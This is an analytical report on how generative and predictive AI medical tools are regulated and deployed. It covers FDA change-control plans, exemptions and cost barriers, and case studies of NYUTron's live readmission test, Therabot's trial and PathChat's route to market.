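The FDA's discussion paper scores each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In the FDA's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the score, because the FDA would judge what the output leads people to do. Advising everyone to go to hospital would also count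 as harmful.

Testing would then resemble the assessment of a doctor. It would start with benchmarks covering safety, clinical knowledge, consistency and performance in different groups of patients. More realistic tests would follow, which might use past cases, a silent trial, actors playing patients, or a prospective study. The device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, not just the underlying model. That is sensible, because Wind and colleagues found that the same models' dangerous errors varied with the material they were given.

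*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies a gap in this plan. Device makers normally start with a specification and test whether the product meets it, but the paper doesn't explain how to write one for software with such varied outputs. A specification could include a testable requirement such as "advises emergency care for crushing chest pain", but "answers medical questions well" isn't testable, even with an exam score.

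### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker update a device without a new application each time, provided the regulator has accepted the plan and the update stays within it. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the possible effects on safety. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress authorised them.

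UpDoc's changes must preserve the fixed dosing logic and the core clinical decisions, so the company may be able to improve the conversation but not let a language model start choosing doses.

A plan for a product that answers any medical question would be much harder to write. Suppose a plan lets the maker install a new model if it makes no serious errors in 300 fresh test cases. If a doctor needs ten minutes to check each answer, every update will take 50 hours of checking. By the rule of three, a pass suggests an error rate below about 1%, but a version with a true error rate of 1% would still have a 5% chance of passing (0.99^300). If the maker tried 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is about 45%. A plan for frequent updates therefore needs either a stricter test or continued checks after release.

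A device that sends questions to another company's model could also behave differently after that company updates the model, and the device maker may not know about the update. The device maker can contract for a fixed version and notice of changes, and it can rerun stored cases to detect unannounced changes. The FDA has also suggested that model developers voluntarily file confidential details of their training data, known failures and update policies with the agency. Device makers could then refer to a file in their applications without seeing its contents. The paper acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to take part.

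The EU and China have similar arrangements. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Chinese review guidelines treat a retrained model as a major update if its performance differs significantly from the registered version's.

### Whether the exemptions are too wide

Under current rules, the most used products receive some of the lightest scrutiny. UpDoc, which has FDA clearance, is starting at a few health systems, while OpenEvidence handles millions of clinical encounters a month. According to the health department, the FDA has authorised no generative product. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies will stay there until the rules are clearer. Kellie Owens, a medical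 ethicist at NYU, considers general chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

Some exempt products have still been tested. Researchers have published many evaluations of OpenEvidence, for example. But no regulator decides what those tests must cover, and the company can replace the tested version the next day.

Opponents of wider regulation worry about delay and cost. More than 96% of AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which limits how many uses a maker can seek approval for at one time. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association argues that this limit may slow adoption and raise costs as AI systems take on new uses. The limit would be especially restrictive for a general model with hundreds of uses.

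Fixed costs also favour large developers. If the evidence for approval cost $3 million, that would be about $4 per monthly user for OpenEvidence but more than $1,100 per user for Duke's Scout, which could be enough to end a university project. UpDoc, a company with $18 million in funding, is a partial counterexample because it obtained clearance in under three months. It did so by choosing one narrow task with a close precedent, which a general question-answering service cannot do.

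The argument from delay also depends on how much the tools help patients. If a tool prevented one death in every 10,000 uses, a year's wait would lead to many preventable deaths. No trial has yet shown a benefit like that. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult showed no clear reduction in treatment failures.

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy whose clients would benefit from cheaper applications, but its argument is sound for faults that reviewers can recognise. It is weaker for severe harms, because monitoring would detect them only after some patients had been harmed. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but has been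 reluctant to make them in practice, and that some of the monitoring might require new legal powers.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for monitoring. When the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices already in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on existing rules (MedTech Dive).

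Without requiring full approval, governments could make companies with exempt products number their versions, keep a record of changes and report serious incidents. These duties would cost much less than a clinical study, and they would help outside testers and doctors, who now don't know which version they used and don't hear about errors that others have found. They would not establish that a product is safe, so high-risk uses would still need evidence before release.

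A new US policy on generative AI medical devices could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance several years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's new discussion paper doesn't settle which generative tools count as devices, so a hospital may have to decide whether to use a tool without knowing if the FDA will regulate it.

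## Taking an academic model into clinical use

University hospitals face the same legal uncertainty when they build their own tools, but a research team must first check the licences on its data and base model, rebuild the research code, connect it to live records and test it before staff rely on it. Most teams never finish this work, and *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that hospitals never use the overwhelming majority of published predictive algorithms.

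NYU Langone's NYUTron is one of the best-documented exceptions. The health system trained it on its own clinical notes two years before Lang1, connected it to its record system and published the results of a live test.

### Licences on data and base models

A licence can stop a project before engineering begins. PhysioNet's licence for MIMIC notes permits their use only for scientific research. A hospital that wants to treat patients with a model trained on those notes needs legal advice on whether the restriction also applies to the model's parameters.

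The base model's licence can also restrict commercial use. Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 for non-commercial research. *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several academic models built on it, including ChatDoctor, BenTsao and Visual Med-Alpaca. A company could not sell any of them without Meta's permission. Visual Med-Alpaca was also trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Whether a medical image assistant competes with ChatGPT is debatable, but few hospitals would want to risk a legal dispute over it.

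A team can get around a restrictive licence by retraining on a different base model, but it then has to repeat its tests. NYUTron's developers avoided this problem by using BERT, a published design for models that analyse text rather than generate it, and training the model entirely on the hospital's own notes.

### Rebuilding the code

Research code often consists of scripts that only their author can run, and the author may be a student about to graduate. A product needs a quality system, because without one nobody can tell which version of the data produced which version of the model.

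For a medical device, this documentation has to cover all of its development. In their assessment of possible uses of language models at Lausanne University Hospital, Carra and colleagues point out that a team adapting a general model usually can't meet that requirement for the base model. Its developer probably didn't follow medical-device rules, and may not publish the records even if it did. A hospital that trains a model from scratch, as NYU Langone did, at least controls all the records it would need.

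Someone must also accept legal responsibility as the manufacturer for as long as the device is in use. A university department is poorly placed to do this. Research grants mostly pay for new findings, so the money often runs out around the time the paper appears.

The computing can be cheap. NYUTron has only 109 million parameters, and NYU Langone estimates that hosting it in the cloud costs less than $1,000 a year. The table gives the main figures available. The first two are probably too high because they use the rental price implied by Lang1's training costs, which was for newer chips.

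| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pretraining NYUTron (24 chips for three weeks) | About $47,000 |
| One fine-tuning run (eight chips for six hours) | About $190 |
| Hosting NYUTron | Under $1,000 a year |
| On-site hardware for a 65-billion-parameter model, by Lausanne's estimate | At least $60,000, plus energy and staff |
| FDA fee for a 510(k) application, 2026 | About $26,000, less for small companies |

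The table leaves out staff costs, which are probably higher than all five items combined. Two engineers on $150,000 each would cost more than that in a year.

### Connecting to the record system

In the live test, when a doctor signed a discharge summary in Epic, a standard data connection called FHIR sent the text to a server at the hospital. The server, which had two gaming graphics cards, ran NYUTron and passed the prediction to a second machine, which stored it and emailed it to the doctor.

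Live data often differ from training data. NYUTron's training notes came from a database export, but the live notes contained web formatting code that the team had to remove. Timing can cause a worse problem, because staff may not enter a diagnosis code until days after admission. A model trained on completed charts might therefore depend on information that doesn't yet exist when a doctor needs the prediction. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues left diagnoses out of the conventional model they used for comparison on length of stay.

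The connection also makes the hospital dependent on its record vendor. Reading notes through a standard interface is fairly easy, but showing a score on the screen where doctors already work depends on features the vendor controls. In CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs, NYU Langone's head of applied AI, says he has seen organisations invest heavily in tools that clinicians did not adopt because using them meant leaving their normal workflow. Epic also has a commercial interest, since its Curiosity model predicts readmission too, so a hospital that wants to connect its own model may have to negotiate with a competitor. Nothing suggests that Epic has obstructed NYUTron.

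### NYUTron's live test

NYUTron was pretrained on 7.25 million clinical notes about 387,144 patients, written at four hospitals between January 2011 and May 2020. The model learned to fill in the 15% of tokens that were hidden from it. The researchers then fine-tuned it on discharge notes labelled with whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days.

The model's AUROC was 0.841 on notes chosen at random from the same years as the training notes, 0.802 on notes from later months, and 0.787 in the live test from January to April 2022. Testing only on the random notes would therefore have noticeably overestimated how well the model performed in the hospital.

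The live test covered 29,286 discharges. The results in the table are reconstructed from the published catch rate (82.3%) and the share of flags that were correct (20.6%).

| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | About 10,390 | About 13,080 |
| Not flagged | 579 | About 15,630 | About 16,210 |
| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

NYUTron flagged 45% of all discharged patients, or about 109 a day. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to an automated text message, but a team of nurses could not visit so many people at home.

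Many of the correct flags were also no help in preventing readmissions. Six doctors reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had predicted and found that 39 were planned, for example for another round of treatment. They judged only 27 preventable. If that sample is typical, about one in 18 of all the model's flags identified a preventable readmission. The model gave the planned readmissions an average risk of 82% and the unplanned ones 32%, so its highest-ranked patients would include many the hospital already expected back. Some of its AUROC must come from recognising these easy cases.

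NYUTron's results looked better in an earlier comparison, in which it and six doctors each read 20 discharge notes. NYUTron caught 82% of the patients who returned to hospital, against a median of 50% for the doctors, and both wrongly flagged 11% of those who did not return. But that 11% was one patient out of nine, and NYUTron's rate in the live test was about 40%. Five of the six doctors were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery trainees, who may not be the best judges of patients from other departments.

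It is unclear whether the live test was a true silent trial. Jiang and colleagues call it "non-interventional", but their description of the software includes the emails to doctors. If a doctor received a warning and prevented a readmission, the correct prediction would have counted as a false alarm. A silent trial avoids this by storing the predictions where only the evaluators can see them.

Such a trial can be short at a large hospital. Measuring an 82% catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 230 readmissions. NYU Langone had that many every eight or nine days, although evaluators must then wait a month for the outcomes. A hospital with ten discharges a day and the same readmission rate would need almost seven months. Even a large hospital should run the trial for longer, because Jiang and colleagues found that NYUTron's performance varied from month to month.

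### What became of NYUTron

The usual next step after a silent trial is a supervised pilot, in which a small group of staff see the output and someone checks what they do with it. NYU Langone seems to have moved quickly, reporting soon after the paper appeared that its hospitals were using the readmission tool and that the team was considering around a hundred more tasks.

The team also planned to test whether acting on the predictions would reduce readmissions, as Healthcare IT News reported in *NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions*. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, confirmed the plan in Healthcare Innovation's *Q&A*. The team does not seem to have published any results.

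NYUTron flagged more than enough patients in four months for a randomised trial of extra help, so too few patients can't be the reason. If half of the flagged patients were randomly chosen to get the help, the trial would need about 11,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the readmission rate from 20.6% to 18.5%. Paying for the help would be harder than finding the patients. The help would also have to be very effective, because a fall of that size means preventing more than a third of the preventable readmissions.

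Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) randomised 9,959 low-risk patients at 19 hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, to usual care or a programme of medication checks, appointments and weekly calls. In the programme, 7.7% of patients returned within 30 days, compared with 8.2% in usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that even a large study of this kind may not find a clear benefit. It did not involve a language model and its patients were at low risk, so it provides little evidence about NYUTron's accuracy.

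NYU Langone also began offering NYUTron to others through its Consortium for Operational Medical AI, which charges non-profit hospitals $100,000 a year for three years and supplies five starter models, software and monthly meetings. According to NYU Langone's *COMAI Member Benefits*, members may use NYUTron internally but not commercially, and must contribute at least two applications a year to a shared collection. The number of hospitals that have joined is unclear.

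The Nature paper weakens the case for paying. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GatorTron, which Nvidia had made available for download, on all of NYU Langone's labelled discharge notes, it predicted readmission as well as NYUTron (0.801 against 0.799). NYUTron was better when the team used only 1,000 labelled notes, but those notes came from the hospital where it was pretrained. At another hospital, neither model would have been pretrained on the local notes. A member is therefore probably paying mainly for the software and for help from people who have done this before.

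By 2026, NYU Langone had a new use for NYUTron in a discharge tool that predicts which patients will need a skilled nursing facility, so that staff can start the paperwork early. OpenAI's GPT-4 first condenses the admission note into a short summary of seven risk factors, such as whether the patient lives alone, and NYUTron then makes its prediction from that summary. Washington Square News (2026), NYU's student newspaper, reported in February that doctors would get the tool within two or three months. *AI in Healthcare*, a set of slides from April (Aphinyanaphongs, 2026), lists it as live for general medicine patients. A column in Epic's patient list shows the risk as high, intermediate or low, and hovering over it brings up the summary.

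The evidence for this tool is weaker than the evidence for predicting readmission. NYU Langone's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* reports 88% accuracy in a study that used records from 4,000 patients. But only about 15% of the hospital's patients go to a nursing facility, so if the test patients were typical, predicting "home" for everyone would have been about 85% accurate. Nurse case managers who read the same summaries as the model tended to agree with it, which suggests the summaries contain relevant information, but the nurses could not have noticed anything the summaries left out.

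NYU Langone is currently using the tool without a randomised trial. It reports that William Small, who led the study, hopes for one that would show the prediction to some staff and hide it from others.

### Authorisation or an exemption

A team can reduce its legal work by choosing an administrative use. At Lausanne, a working group of 30 staff and patient representatives at first favoured a chatbot to help with clinical decisions. After discussing the options in detail, they ranked the chatbot worst of the seven for safety. Their joint favourites were a tool for sorting incident reports and one for rewriting discharge documents in plain language.

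For a tool with a medical purpose, the EU has an exemption written for hospitals. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own device without a CE mark or a notified body, on several conditions:

- The institution does not make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.
- The device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the institution has a suitable quality system.
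- The institution can justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' specific needs as well.
- It publishes a declaration about the device and gives regulators further information on request.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any faults.

Under these conditions, a hospital avoids outside review but still has to do the engineering work. It could also lose the exemption under the condition about equivalent products if a company launched a suitable one a year after the hospital finished its own. A European hospital could not use the exemption to supply its model to other hospitals, as NYU Langone's consortium does.

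The United States has no equally explicit exemption for hospitals. FDA policy does not treat doctors as manufacturers when they create software solely for their own practice, even if colleagues in the practice use it too. It is less clear whether that would cover a health system with seven inpatient sites. US hospitals commonly run tools they built themselves, supervised by their own committees and without FDA review. Some of these tools are administrative, and others may qualify for the decision-support exemption. Showing the summary behind each prediction, as NYU's discharge tool does, should help meet the requirement that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation.

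Licensing the software to other hospitals weakens the argument that it is only for the developer's own use. NYU Langone asks consortium members for advice on regulatory questions, which suggests that it considers some of them unsettled.

### Keeping the model running

A hospital has to keep funding a model for as long as staff use it. NYU Langone's discharge tool now depends on both NYUTron and an OpenAI model, so an update to OpenAI's model could change the summaries and make NYUTron's predictions worse, even if NYUTron itself had not changed. The hospital would have to retest the two models together after each update, and recalibrate when its patients or practices change.

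Aphinyanaphongs's slides list 128 AI models in use at NYU Langone, some built in-house and some bought, and 153 projects in development. If each live model needed one day of expert review every three months, the hospital would need more than two full-time reviewers. NYU Langone sensibly matches the effort to the risk of each project and keeps documentation that also serves as an inventory, but a research group with one model and no permanent staff could do neither.

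### Therabot and PathChat

Therabot, Dartmouth College's mental health chatbot, was tested in a randomised trial before wide use. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and others published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders, significantly more than among those on the waiting list.

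A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people who get any attention tend to improve more than people who get none. The trial also relied on close supervision. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate Therabot wrote, or about 26 times for every 100 users. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions, far more than a university team could provide.

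Researchers at Harvard and Mass General Brigham built PathChat to answer questions about microscope images of tissue, and described it in *Nature* in 2024. Given the image and the patient's clinical details, it chose the correct diagnosis in about 90% of 105 multiple-choice questions. Modella AI, a university spin-out company, took over development, and in January 2025 the FDA gave PathChat's diagnostic version "breakthrough" status. AstraZeneca bought the company a year later, mainly to speed up its own research on cancer drugs.

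PathChat needs a quality system and a regulatory application, because software that interprets medical images doesn't qualify for the US decision-support exemption. A company could pay for both. But AstraZeneca may get more value from using PathChat in drug research than in hospital laboratories, and the academics who built it no longer choose between the two.

Neither product appears to have FDA authorisation. Therabot has been tested in a randomised trial but has not been generally released, while NYUTron is in daily use without a published trial. The difference seems to come mostly from who could approve clinical use. NYU Langone could decide for itself to use NYUTron, but a chatbot that treats patients at home needs a regulator's permission and someone responsible for it at night.

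### Three ways forward

An academic team can license its model to a company, use it within a single hospital, or abandon it and adapt a commercial model to local data.

| Route | Who is responsible | Who can check the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| License or sell to a company | The company | A regulator, if the product is a device | The company may change the purpose or drop the product |
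| Stay inside one hospital | The hospital | Its own committees, and outsiders if it publishes | Other hospitals don't benefit, and outside review is rarely required |
| Adapt a commercial model | The hospital and the supplier, by contract | The hospital can test outputs but not inspect the model | The supplier can change or withdraw the model |

The third route is the easiest to start. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, researchers at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, used GPT-4 to draft parts of discharge summaries inside a secure environment. They did not need to train a model. They developed their prompts on 43 hospital stays but kept only nine stays for the final test. Even if all nine summaries had been free of serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could have been as high as 28%.

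Privacy law can make this route more expensive. Lausanne's rules require the hospital to de-identify patient data before sending it to outside computers, and Carra and colleagues consider de-identification software too unreliable to use without checking its output. They cite a set of chest X-ray reports for which up to 30 people had to review more than 850,000 pieces of text.

Most hospitals would probably do best to fine-tune an existing pretrained model on local outcomes. Jiang and colleagues recommend this for hospitals with limited computing power, and their comparison with GatorTron supports the recommendation. Selling to a company makes more sense for a product like PathChat, which does much the same job in every laboratory and needs regulatory approval anyway.

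The effect on the assurance gap depends on the route into clinical use. NYU Langone narrowed the gap for readmission by testing NYUTron on live patients and publishing the false alarms, which is more than most companies have done. It then gave the model a different task with a different kind of input, for which the readmission results provide little assurance. A hospital that keeps a model in-house can collect the best evidence because it can follow its own patients, but it has little obligation to collect or publish that evidence. A company seeking authorisation has to produce evidence, though the public may see only a summary. Therabot's gap is currently small because hardly anyone can use it.

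### The survey's list of obstacles

In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues list five obstacles to moving academic models into practice: limited data, the balance between performance and practicality, clinical and regulatory compliance, cooperation between disciplines, and technical problems such as hardware. They base the list on their general comparison of academia and industry, not on a study of projects that succeeded or failed.

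Practicality seems to have been the main obstacle. NYUTron had an AUROC that looked good, but the model flagged nearly half the patients, and Therabot worked under staff supervision. NYUTron had a decade of notes, so limited data was not an obstacle, though differences between exported and live notes created extra work. Hardware was a minor problem because two graphics cards were enough, but it would matter more to a hospital that wanted to run a very large model on site.

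The survey is wrong to treat a rigorous trial and regulatory approval as necessary for every product. NYUTron entered use with neither, and the FDA cleared UpDoc, the insulin tool, without requiring a clinical test of the product. NYUTron may have got so far partly because doctors, computer scientists, Nvidia staff and the hospital's own analytics unit cooperated on it, so the survey could still be right about teams without those connections.

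The list omits four obstacles that are obvious from these cases: restrictive licences, dependence on the record vendor, lack of money after publication, and the need for someone to take legal responsibility. NYU Langone could overcome most of them because it was both the developer and the hospital. A university department without a hospital would face all four. If it gave up, there would probably be little record of the attempt, because researchers seldom publish papers about models that nobody used.
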